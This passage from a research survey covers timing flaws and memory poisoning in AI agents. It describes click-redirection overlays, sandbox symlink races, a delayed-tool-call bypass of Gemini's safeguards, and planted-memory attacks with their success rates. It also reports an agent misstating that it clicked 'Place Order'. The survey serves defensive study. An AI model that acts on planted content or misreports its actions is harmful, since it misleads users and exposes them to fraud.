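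Louck uses a separate mechanism against TOCTOU flaws, in which the user's approval is a single-use token that records the tool, the value and the amount. Changing the payee after approval voids the token. Origin labels would not catch that change if the new payee came from a trusted source.

Checks of a memory's origin also fail to catch outdated memories. Shen and colleagues point out that the revoked policy in their tests came from the organisation itself, so it passes any such check. Catching it requires checking whether the policy is still in force when the agent retrieves it. *TRACE* (2026), a method for governing memory in multi-agent systems, likewise distinguishes a memory's source from its current validity.

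A check at retrieval can still help against planted memories if it tests something new. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) contrasts screening content for danger when it is written with ranking entries at retrieval by how far to trust each one relative to the others that match. A system can sometimes judge this relative trust even when it can't tell whether the content is dangerous.

### Seventeen security advisories

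Vendors' advisories on flaws they have fixed show that some of these failures occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 of them: 13 for OpenClaw, two for Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and two for Claude Code. In five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it:

| Product | Approved | What changed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The script's contents | Compare the script with a snapshot from the approval |
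| OpenClaw | A command | The folders searched for programs, so that the name led to a different program | Confirm that the name leads to the approved program |
| OpenClaw | A working folder | The target of a symbolic link | Refuse a working folder that is a link |
| OpenClaw | An action queued for a connected device | The operator's policy, which became stricter | Check the policy on delivery to the device |
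| Cursor | An entry for an MCP server | The command in the entry | Ask again when the entry changes |

The stricter policy is a withdrawn permission, and the other four are changed facts. The fix for the queued action checks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the action, but the device carries it out afterwards, so a policy change between those two steps could still come too late to stop it.

The other twelve involved no intervening change. In four OpenClaw cases, the program or arguments that ran differed from those the approval covered. For instance, a standing approval for one exact command also allowed the same program with other arguments. In two cases, one in OpenClaw and one in Cursor, the prompt left out some of the arguments. Four more OpenClaw approvals carried over, one to a different folder, two to a different device and one to different environment settings. In the last two cases,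 Claude Code installed a plugin from the tip of a branch when the user had approved a fixed version with the same name, and extended trust in one folder to another folder's commands.

Six of the twelve repairs recorded more information with the approval or showed more to the user. The other six compared what was about to run with what the user or policy had allowed. Rechecking files for changes would have fixed none of the twelve. Vendors assigned MITRE's TOCTOU category to four of the five cases with a change and to none of the twelve without one, which fits the narrow view. This support is modest because most of the labels concern a single product.

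Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory or vulnerability record had to name a fixed version, an approval (or an allowlist entry or operator policy), and a lasting effect outside its scope. The rules excluded errors in parsing commands, forged or self-granted approvals, and actions that ran with no approval at all. Santos-Grueiro also left out four advisories whose inclusion could be disputed, for example because they named no lasting effect or no approver. An LLM agent then applied the rules independently to all 21 candidates, and its inclusion decisions matched Santos-Grueiro's for 18 of them.

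These rules exclude actions without an approval, which leaves almost no room for content that nobody checked. The absence of memory poisoning from the 17 cases is therefore not evidence that it is rare. The four disputed cases affect the result less. If all of them had involved a change, the split would have been twelve to nine instead of twelve to five.

The counts also depend on what researchers looked for and what vendors chose to publish. Thirteen of the 17 advisories are for one product, which may have unusual weaknesses or a vendor that publishes more advisories. Santos-Grueiro states that the advisories are not an estimate of a general failure rate. Calculating that rate would require the total number of approvals these products handled, which the advisories don't include.

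## Changes that slip in during a single task

Experiments can measure how long an agent's window of vulnerability lasts and what an attacker can do during it, whereas advisories cannot provide a failure rate. For an agent that works through a screen, the window opens when the agent takes a screenshot and closes when the program performs the action the model chose, such as a click at a certain position. The screen can change while the model processes the image and, often, writes out its reasoning.

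Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and click on ten tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, controlled a Linux desktop. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Xu cites a similar range, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, for agents on Android phones. Drawing a new window takes tens of milliseconds, so an attacker has plenty of time to open one before the agent clicks. A person also needs a moment to react but keeps watching the screen and will often notice a pop-up, whereas the agent sees nothing between screenshots.

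Agents that exchange text with their tools are faster, but the model still accounts for most of the delay. In two logs that Lilienthal and Hong published, each model turn took between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds, while an ordinary tool call took less than 0.1 seconds. The window between reading a file and relying on it includes every intervening turn.

### Between two tool calls

In an August 2025 study, Lilienthal and Hong examined the gap between one tool call and a later one that depends on it. They built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts. Each AgentDojo task has a reference sequence of tool calls that completes it. From 97 tasks, Lilienthal and Hong removed those about prompt injection and those with fewer than two calls, which left 66. They then read each reference sequence and labelled the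 task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

The 56 flaws are only possible ones. Lilienthal and Hong ran no attacks and did not alter a calendar or an inbox while an agent was working. Their label omits one of the three requirements known from Unix, that someone is able to make the change in time. The change might also do little harm in many of the tasks. The 85% figure therefore shows how often ordinary tasks depend on earlier readings, not how often attacks succeed.

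Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences using GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. One rewrites the user's request before the agent starts planning. For example, "check whether a user has permissions, then delete their folder" becomes an instruction to delete the folder only if the user has permissions at the exact time of deletion. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the tasks were too explicit to leave much room for a different plan, and that vaguer requests might benefit more. But a difference of two plans could easily be ordinary variation between runs. More fundamentally, an agent whose only tools are "look up permissions" and "delete folder" can't do both at once, however the request is worded.

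Another defence monitors the sequence of tool calls. GPT-4o first examined every ordered pair of tools and marked those in which the first reads something and the second changes it. When an agent is about to complete a marked pair, the monitor halts the call and alerts the user. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases on the reference sequences, or about 14 of 56, and 14% on the sequences that the agent actually planned. The area under the curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, was 0.62 on the reference sequences and 0.57 on the planned ones. For a detector with only yes-or-no output, this is the average of the share of vulnerable cases it catches and the share of safe cases it lets through. The monitor therefore seems to have raised almost no false alarms, though the benchmark has only ten safe tasks. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the missed cases to the monitor's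 use of tool descriptions alone, whereas they had also considered the user's request and the agent's plan.

The third defence, tool fusing, replaces a marked pair of calls with a single tool that performs both. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. However, one of the published logs suggests that fusing protects less than this reduction implies. The agent's task was to find the channel where Alice had asked about a coffee mug and reply there. It listed the channels, read the messages in each, chose a channel and wrote its reply. The monitor recognised a marked pair ("list channels", "send message") only when the agent proposed to send the reply. It then substituted the fused tool, which listed the channels again and immediately sent the reply.

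By then the model had already decided, based on messages it had read about 0.8 seconds earlier, and the fused tool did not read them again. If Alice had deleted her question in the meantime, the reply would still have gone out. A second listing of the channels helps only if the tool compares it with the first, and the paper describes no such comparison. The 0.07 seconds is therefore the gap after an additional check, and the information behind the decision is as old as before. A fused tool could do better by accepting a condition, such as "post this only if Alice's message is still there".

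With all three defences, the share of executed tasks containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or by about three tasks in 66. The 12% is surprisingly low, because the hand labels marked 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable. One likely explanation is that it includes only vulnerabilities the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight tasks, which is 12% of 66. If so, the fall to 8% could mean that there were fewer vulnerabilities or that the monitor missed more of them.

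### When a click lands on something else

Jiang and colleagues study a shorter interval, between when an agent observes a web page and when it acts on it. Their attacker controls a page the agent visits but cannot access the browser, the agent program or the model. The attacker can only schedule changes to the page, as many ordinary sites do. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads late and partly covers the spot where a reader would click to continue.

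They write s_c for the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u for its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) for the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable if

s_c ≠ s_u ∧ Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

Suppose a page shows a "Continue Reading" button, and the agent decides to click at the point 400 pixels across and 300 down. Call this action a. When the agent looked, Bind(a, s_c) was the "Continue Reading" button. While the model was working, the page displayed a subscription prompt whose "Subscribe Now" button covers the same point, so Bind(a, s_u) is now "Subscribe Now". The agent carries out exactly the action it chose, and the user gets a subscription form. If only a clock in the corner had changed, the two states would still differ, but the click would reach the right button and there would be no vulnerability. The second half of the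 condition therefore does the work. (It even implies the first, because one action can't refer to two different things in identical states.)

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb, with nine constructed pages that change on a fixed schedule, and added five real websites. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases:

| What changes | Constructed pages | Real websites | Agents that failed |
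|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up over a link; a rotating advertisement; an advertisement that loads late | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price; a stock price; the number of items left; an auction bid | Prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap; a shared Google Sheets cell | 10 of 10 |
| Expired state | A one-time password; a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to prove the visitor is human) | None | 10 of 10 |

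The seven agents that failed on layout failed in all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) tell the browser to click a particular page element, such as a button, rather than a position. The browser finds the element by an identifier or by its place in the page's structure. If an advertisement pushes the button down, the click still lands on it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails without hitting anything else. How an agent clicks matters more than what it can see. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed on layout like the agents that work from screenshots.

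An element's identifier is still like a file path in that the browser looks it up when the agent acts, and whoever controls the page decides what it leads to. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that changing identifiers can mislead these agents too, but none of the constructed layout cases, as described, moves an identifier from one button to another. The three agents' perfect record on layout therefore comes from pages that weren't designed to defeat this kind of agent.

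Acting on elements doesn't help when the button stays the same but the result of clicking it changes. In the ticket case, the user asks the agent to buy if the price is $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 by the time it clicks, so the agent clicks the correct button and spends $100 more than the user allowed. This fits the Bind condition only if the binding includes the price, which the definition permits because it counts values as well as elements. The one-time password case fits less well, because the digits and the box stay the same and only the code's validity changes. It is still a time-of-check flaw in the ordinary sense, because the code was valid when the agent read it and expired before the agent used it.

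The real websites are weaker evidence of danger than the constructed pages. On Yahoo Finance, the agent had to report Apple's current share price, which updates every few seconds, and it failed if the price on the page had changed by the time it answered. Almost anything that takes several seconds to reply would fail this test, often by a few cents. The ticket case is closer to real harm, but it is also unfair to the agent because the page after the click doesn't show the new price. Jiang and colleagues scored only whether the agent acted on an outdated page, not what an attacker could gain.

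### Validation before execution

As a defence, Jiang and colleagues propose checking, immediately before each action, whether the page has changed since the agent looked at it. The check uses two functions built into web browsers. MutationObserver records elements that appear or disappear, changes to text, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does, such as a link's destination or whether a button is disabled. ResizeObserver records changes in the size of visible elements. Both start when the agent observes the page and run while the model plans. If they have recorded nothing when the agent is ready to act, the program performs the action. Otherwise it aborts the action and notifies the user.

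They added this to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if even one run went wrong. The agent failed all 14 cases without the defence and none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action. For comparison, they also told the model in its instructions to be careful about page updates, which made no measurable difference. A warning can't help much when the page changes after the model last looks at it.

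However, an aborted action counts as a success for the defence even if the user gets nothing done. Stopping the agent from submitting an expired password still leaves the user unable to log in, and Jiang and colleagues list blocking a task as one of the attacker's goals. A hostile page that keeps changing could block an agent with this defence indefinitely.

Harmless pages can cause the same trouble. The validator aborts after any change it has recorded, whether or not the target of the action has changed, so it tests s_c ≠ s_u with cosmetic changes filtered out. Jiang and colleagues note that advertisements and other moving parts can cause unnecessary pauses, but they did not measure how often. As a rough estimate, if harmless changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that none arrives during T seconds of planning is e^(−λT). With an average of one change every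 five seconds and ten seconds of planning, this is e^(−2), or about 14%, so the validator would abort about six actions in seven.

A narrower check would compare only the intended target and the values the decision depended on. It would abort less often, but someone would have to work out which values those were, since a program can't easily infer them from a click. For the ticket, the price matters and perhaps the date does too, but the number of people viewing the page doesn't.

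Some of the window also remains. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action, and the browser may report a change slightly late. To estimate the risk, they suppose that planning takes a random time, uniformly distributed between a and b seconds, and that the attacker schedules one change in advance. If the remaining gap w is shorter than b − a, the attacker's best chance of hitting it is

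w / (b − a).

They estimated planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, so the formula gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The attacker succeeded less often in trials. A change scheduled at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts, and one at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000. Jiang and colleagues point out that real planning times don't have such exact limits, which may explain part of the tenfold difference.

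Two or three successes in a thousand is a low rate for one user making one purchase, but a popular site could still catch several agents a day. Both attackers were also guessing at the timing. Jiang and colleagues argue that a page can't observe when the model finishes planning, but it may be enough for the page to react to a sign that a click is coming, such as the pointer moving towards a button. Dean and Hu's defence for Unix also looked safe until Borisov and colleagues found ways to tell what the program was doing. Jiang and colleagues would like browsers to offer a combined operation, in which the agent submits a click with a condition on its target and the browser performs the click only if the condition holds.

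### Attacks on a whole desktop

Few other researchers have tested any of this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* sorts 39 papers by main subject and places only two under time-of-check flaws. Xu's trials come closest to a replication, although they use new attacks and a different setting. In these trials, the attacker runs a program on the same desktop as the agent, with the user's ordinary permissions, and changes the screen one second after the agent takes a screenshot.

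In the most effective attack using a separate window, the window stayed hidden while the agent looked at a checkout page, then appeared on top of the "Place Order" button. Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the attacker's window in all 45 trials and reported that it had clicked "Place Order". GPT-4o clicked the window in 57.8% of trials and Qwen3.6-plus, a model from Alibaba, in none. Xu had positioned the window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen missed it because it aimed 5 to 20 pixels too low, not because it showed better judgement. A second attack placed an invisible layer over the web page that sent the order form to the attacker. It succeeded in all trials with Claude and Qwen and in 91.1% with GPT-4o. Cruder methods did worse with Claude. A full-screen warning captured two thirds of its clicks, while a small corner banner and an ordinary dialog box captured none.

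An attacker who can already run programs under the user's account could read or delete the user's files without the agent's help. Xu's results are better evidence of how easily someone can redirect an agent's click than of how much an attacker gains by doing so.

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first. It aborts if the area around the click looks different, if more than 0.2% of the other pixels have changed, or if a new window has opened with a suspicious word in its title. With Claude, it stopped all 180 attacks that used separate windows, adding less than 0.1 seconds each time. Checking for new windows didn't catch the hidden window, which was already on the list of windows before it appeared. Only the comparison around the click caught it. With the invisible layer, 44 of 45 clicks still went to the attacker, and the defence stopped the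 other one by accident, because of a small animation in the browser.

It also raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but those trials took place on a desktop with little other activity. On Xu's 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. One animated advertisement could change more pixels than that in every window.

Jiang and colleagues' validator monitors the page's structure, so it might catch an invisible layer on the page but can't detect another program's window. Xu's validator compares screenshots, so it can detect the window but not the invisible layer. An agent that controls a whole desktop probably needs both checks, and Xu leaves combining them for future work.

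### File races in agent sandboxes

Some agents are exposed to the old Unix flaw in nearly its original form. The agent program OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox, OpenShell, which lets them write only inside a chosen folder. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) that OpenShell checked that a path lay inside the folder and then wrote to the path in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker could put a symbolic link at that path and redirect the write to a file outside the folder. The attacker would first need code running in the sandbox, which could come from a malicious plugin or a successful prompt injection.

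The flaw, CVE-2026-44112, affected versions up to 2026.4.21. OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), which carries OpenClaw's advisory, describes the repair in version 2026.4.22. OpenShell now works out where a path really leads, refuses links in the final position and in the folders above it, and writes through functions restricted to the permitted folder. The last measure matters most because a write that can't leave the folder doesn't depend on an earlier check. A matching flaw affected reading. The fix, described in OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), holds on to the opened file and verifies it before returning any of its contents.

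OpenClaw's file handling performs both steps after the model has chosen its action, so rechecking the screen or using a faster model would not have prevented the attack.

Its severity score rose within a week. On 6 May, NVD's *CVE-2026-44112 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gave a score of 6.0 out of 10 and rated the attack as complex. By 13 May, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), the official record, had raised the score to 8.4, and to 9.6 on an older version of the scale. The revised scores rate the attack as simple and include damage outside the sandbox. Including that damage is clearly right, since the attack's purpose is to escape the sandbox. Whether the race is easy to win is harder to judge without published trials. The record also contains a 7 May assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists no known exploitation and rates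 the attack as not automatable.

Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* reports a race similar to OpenClaw's in Claude Code on macOS, which Anthropic rated 7.7. A malicious project could run commands inside the sandbox that swapped a parent directory, causing Claude Code's file-editing tool to overwrite a file to which the sandbox denied access. The editing tool runs outside the sandbox with wider permissions, much like the setuid print program. As Bishop and Dilger's formula for paths predicts, an attacker needed control of only one directory above the file.

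## False information planted in an agent's memory

Planting a false entry in an agent's long-term memory doesn't require the precise timing that swapping a file does. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) give a simple example in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. An agent reads its user's inbox, and an attacker sends a message saying that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent saves the new address. When the user later asks it to email the colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker.

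Planting a false claim works only if the agent saves it in a form that keeps its meaning, a later request retrieves it, and the model then acts on it.

When the email arrives, the agent program has a record of who sent it. That information is lost if the saved entry contains only the colleague's name and the new address. It can also be lost before the entry is written. Dash and colleagues point out that when a prompt contains several sources, a model can't reliably identify which one a statement came from, so a model that writes a memory from such a prompt may be unable to identify whose claim it is saving. When the agent later retrieves the entry, the attacker's sentence appears alongside things the user really said.

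### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what prompts the agent to save something and in what determines the content.

An attacker can plant a false memory by explicitly instructing the agent to save it. Designers intend for agents to save what users ask them to remember, but an attacker can put the same request on a web page, and the agent saves that too. In a subtler version, the attacker instructs the agent to save a claim if the user answers "yes". The agent then asks an ordinary question, and when the user agrees, the save appears to follow from the user's own reply.

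Under a standing retention policy, the system prompt tells the agent to keep whatever seems relevant or important, so an attacker doesn't need to give any instruction. A plausible statement of company policy may be enough. Another option is a record of a supposedly successful earlier job that included downloading settings from the attacker's server. The agent may save the record as experience and repeat the download next time.

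During **compaction**, the model condenses the history and stores the summary. This happens when the history reaches a set length or the session ends. A model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can repeat a claim in different words so that the summary is more likely to include it. The attacker can also use a long document to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context window.

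After finishing an unfamiliar task, an agent can write up the steps as a skill for later use. If a hostile file caused one of those steps, the skill includes it. Some agents also refine their skills and count every run without an error as confirmation, so Dash and colleagues expect a bad step to become more firmly embedded over time. Their experiments did not follow a skill long enough to test this.

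The channels also differ in how hard it would be to record where information came from. A program could easily attach the sender's name to a sentence copied from an email. A compacted summary may merge a user's statement and text from a web page into one sentence, and neither source would be a correct label for the whole sentence. The agent carried out the steps of a saved procedure itself, so a label naming the agent as the source would be accurate but would still hide the attacker.

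### Writing and use in MPBench

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones, to measure these attacks. In an attack case, the agent does a task that involves hostile text, and a judge model then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's claim or a paraphrase of it. The agent then gets a related question in a new session, and the judge decides whether its answer or actions reflect the claim. The agents were OpenClaw and Hermes, a Nous Research agent that can write its own skills. Both used GPT-OSS-120B with default settings.

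On average, the attacks wrote to OpenClaw's memory in 34.25% of cases and to Hermes's in 66.67%. Among the cases with a successful write, the claim influenced the later session in 17.40% for OpenClaw and 64.70% for Hermes. Because the second rate counts only the successful writes, the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish is

P(written and used) = P(written) × P(used | written).

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Used, if written | Both | Hermes: written | Used, if written | Both |
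|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Instruction that waits for a "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible fact that fits the retention policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
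| Bad step in a saved skill | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

The gap between the two agents is largest for plausible facts, which succeeded end to end about once in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than once in four on Hermes, with the same model making the decisions. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the agents' designs. Hermes has a looser retention policy and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, so it writes more often. It also puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves an old entry only if the agent decides to search for it. This explanation fits the figures well, but the experiment compared two complete products rather than changing one feature at a time, so it can't determine how much each feature contributes.

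Dash and colleagues also say that attacks with recognisable instructions work better on OpenClaw than attacks that merely look like information. This holds on average but not for every attack. OpenClaw saved plain instructions less often than invented success records. Making the instruction wait for the user's "yes" raised the write rate from 18% to 68%, although the agent seldom acted on those entries later.

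For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark simulated delivery by placing the hostile text in a block beside the user's request, labelling it as external data and telling the agent not to trust it. A real agent would have fetched the text with a tool and probably received no such warning. The warning should have made the attacks harder, so real rates could be higher, but a real inbox or website would also surround the hostile text with other material, which could lower them. The follow-up questions made the attacks more likely to succeed, since each one concerned the subject of the planted claim. The 27% for Hermes is therefore the risk when the user returns to that subject, and the risk in an arbitrary later session would be lower.

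### One planted text, five memory systems

Earlier attacks assumed the attacker had more access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker could place entries directly in the agent's memory. MINJA (2025) dropped that assumption, but the attacker could still send requests to the agent, whose saved responses later misled it. Torres and colleagues consider this impractical because an outsider would need the user's login. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, note that it could happen where several users share one memory. Some workplace assistants fit that description reasonably well.

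Newer studies assume an attacker who can only put text where the agent will read it. In *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds one text to one tool result and does nothing more. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks in AgentDojo's four kinds of simulated account. Each task takes place in a new session, so the text can affect later tasks only through memory. *MemoryDojo* includes 155 such series of up to 60 tasks each, and the attacker's aims include getting the agent to transfer $10 or recommend a particular hotel.

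Yang and colleagues connected the same agent to five open-source memory systems. In the 93 series that stay within one kind of account, run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, four of the systems stored at least a fragment of the planted text in at least about 98% of runs. Mem0, which extracts short facts and discards the rest, did so in 61%. The systems differed much more at retrieval. With A-MEM, which searches notes of whole sessions, the text came back in 90% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 21%. With Graphiti, the figures were 33% and 8%. Graphiti also keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns short statements about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the record held the planted text word for word, but the returned statements omitted it. The search therefore acted as a defence, though Graphiti's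 designers may not have intended it as one.

Links between memory entries can make poisoned entries easier to retrieve. Memora stores short facts with links to the sessions they came from, and a search can follow those links. A search that finds a harmless fact can therefore also retrieve a poisoned session that it did not match directly.

The planted text also spread. When an agent retrieves the text and obeys it, the memory system saves a record of that session. Yang and colleagues left retrieved memories out of these records, so new copies had to come from what the agent wrote and did, or from the memory system rewriting older entries. After they used a second model to tune the text for each memory system, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one of these copies. Deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place. A copy's recorded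 source could be the agent's own earlier work, which would look more trustworthy than a stranger's email.

With Letta, a system that keeps some memory permanently in the prompt, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 15% of later tasks before tuning and 46% after. With Graphiti, tuning made little difference (8% to 9%). Results also depended on the model. When GLM-5.3-Flash replaced GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta supplied the poisoned memory in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15%.

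An empty memory makes the attack easier, so Yang and colleagues ran another test in which the agent first stored around 48 harmless conversations and then worked across all four kinds of account. Letta's rate dropped to zero. With Memora, the agent acted on the planted text in 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the runs. Either number could be reported as the attack success rate, but the 45% matters more for a bank transfer because a single transfer is enough to cause harm.

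### Attacks through email and public web pages

Torres and colleagues studied an office assistant that monitors email and calendar invitations. Their attack, GhostWriter, words a message so that its embedding lies close to those of typical office requests, which makes the saved entry more likely to come back. They tried 16 scenarios on five memory agents, each with four models, after every agent had built up memories of a simulated working week. The agents saved about 98% of the planted claims and acted on about 60%. (If the 60% counts only claims that the agent retrieved, which the paper's wording allows, the rate from start to finish is somewhat lower.)

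Most of these agents save every message, which helps explain the 98%. The exceptions were Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before storing it. ExpeL acted on the planted information least often, between 28% and 63% of the time depending on the model, and Torres and colleagues attribute this to the way it treats memories as past examples instead of facts. Yet when they tried ordinary prompt injection, ExpeL followed the injected instructions 92% of the time, while most of the other agents almost never did. So an agent can resist injected instructions and still accept false information, or the reverse.

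Zang and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes text on a page and has no contact with the agent that reads it. They found that the three stages interfere with one another. Across four existing attacks, rewording the text to improve retrieval cut the rate at which it was successfully written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory system's rewriting then cut retrieval from 93.1% to 77.9%, because it removed some of the words that made the text easy to find. Their attack, PipePoison, tests a text on the attacker's own copies of agents and revises it for whichever stage is failing.

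The attacked agents had a thousand ordinary memories, including the correct answers to the test questions. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, the planted claim entered memory in 76.1% of cases and influenced the agent in 73.4%. Without planted text, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases. Against combinations that the attacker had not practised on, the attack succeeded 58% to 74% of the time. Having the correct answers in memory did not protect these agents, although a larger memory store and more competing search results weakened the attack.

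In Zang and colleagues' tests, GhostWriter entered memory in 41.8% of cases and influenced the agent in 32.0%, about half the rates Torres and colleagues found. In the same tests, an adapted version of MINJA influenced the agent in 48.2% of cases, and the attack from *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) did so in 35.7%. Researchers who present a new attack have little reason to optimize older ones, and Zang and colleagues had to adapt some of these to their setting. The choice of memory systems can't fully explain why GhostWriter entered memory less often, because both studies tested Mem0. It entered Mem0's memory in only 34% to 38% of cases in the later study, compared with roughly 90% or more in the original, judging by that study's averages. The two studies also used different models and tasks and delivered the text differently, so the cause remains unclear.

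| Attack or benchmark | How the text reaches the agent | Systems tested | Written | Effect on later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPBench | Documents, messages, web pages and tool results, partly simulated | OpenClaw and Hermes, one model | 34% and 67% of cases | About 5% and 43% of all cases |
| MemoryDojo, untuned text | One tool result | Five memory systems, one model | 61% to 99% of runs | 8% to 21% of later tasks |
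| GhostWriter | An email or calendar invitation | Five memory agents, four models | About 98% of cases | About 60% |
| PipePoison, matched systems | A public page returned by a tool | Three agent frameworks, four memory systems | 76% of cases | 73% of all cases |

The last column mixes different measures, so it can't be used to rank the attacks. In MPBench and MemoryDojo, the outcome depended heavily on which agent or memory system received the text. PipePoison's text was tuned for each of the 12 combinations, and its success rate varied much less, staying between 66% and 80%.

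### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Two of the three reports about commercial products that Dash and colleagues call "real-world incidents" are demonstrations. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, bought a subscription to Google's Gemini to try its memory feature. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, on his site Embrace The Red, gives his goal as using a document to change the stored information. Gemini generally avoids certain sensitive tools while it processes untrusted data, and his technique got around this by delaying the tool call. *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry in an OECD incident database, summarizes the method as one that researchers demonstrated, although its title suggests a crime. Techzine reports that Google and other developers restricted changes to long-term memory after an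 earlier demonstration in which Rehberger got ChatGPT to treat its user as 102 years old.

In *When AI Remembers Too Much*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on a feature that lets Amazon Bedrock agents keep information between sessions. Automation Switch, a technical blog, calls the attack a proof of concept. It shows that the product was open to this kind of attack, but it isn't evidence that criminals used it.

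Microsoft's report of February 2026 may reflect real attempts to plant memories. Its title refers to manipulating AI memory for profit and to "the rise of AI Recommendation Poisoning", and Yang and colleagues cite it as threat intelligence. But neither they nor Dash and colleagues describe what Microsoft observed, and an attempt to plant a memory can fail. The report is therefore a sign of possible use, without a figure for affected users. The shortage of known victims is also weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because Microsoft warns, in a passage that Automation Switch quotes, that users may not notice a poisoned memory and wouldn't know how to check for one.

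### Why injection detectors miss plausible falsehoods

Many agent programs already scan incoming text for prompt injection, but these scanners miss many planted memories. Dash and colleagues tested four of them. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large model to look for injected instructions. It detected 84.44% of the attacks that contained recognisable instructions but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information.

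If two emails announce a colleague's new address in identical words, but one is true and the other false, a detector that examines only the text must classify them the same way. It can't block the false one without also blocking the true one, and training can't change this because the difference lies outside the text. In practice, attackers leave some clues, so detectors do better than this, but Torres and colleagues found that a careful attacker needs to leave very few. With GPT-5.4-mini as its model, PromptArmor caught 85% of their bluntly worded messages and 6% of their politely worded ones.

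Detectors also raise false alarms. PromptArmor wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts in MPBench, which would mean about three false alarms a day for an agent that reads 300 harmless items daily. CommandSans flagged 45%, or 135 items a day. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more often than attacks, at 53% and 23% respectively.

Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of plausible falsehoods from 18% to 47%, so Dash and colleagues are too pessimistic about this detector when they conclude that retraining doesn't meaningfully help. But its false alarm rate also rose, from 0.33% to 5.33%, and it became slightly worse at catching explicit instructions. A single model generated the benchmark's attacks, so a retrained detector may have learned that model's style, which real attackers wouldn't share.

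### Checking a claim before saving it

A check at the moment of writing can use more than the text, for example who sent it and what harm the claim could do if it were false. Torres and colleagues built such a check, called AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each candidate memory, and the program computes a vulnerability score

V = t × (1 − o),

where t depends on the kind of content and o on its origin. The program rejects anything with V of 0.6 or more. An untrusted email has o = 0.2. If it contains an instruction (t = 1.0), V is 0.8 and the program rejects it. If it contains contact details (t = 0.1), V is only 0.08. A plain fact has t = 0, so it passes this test whatever its source.

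The program also requires a usefulness score above 0.4, where

U = 0.6u + 0.4r,

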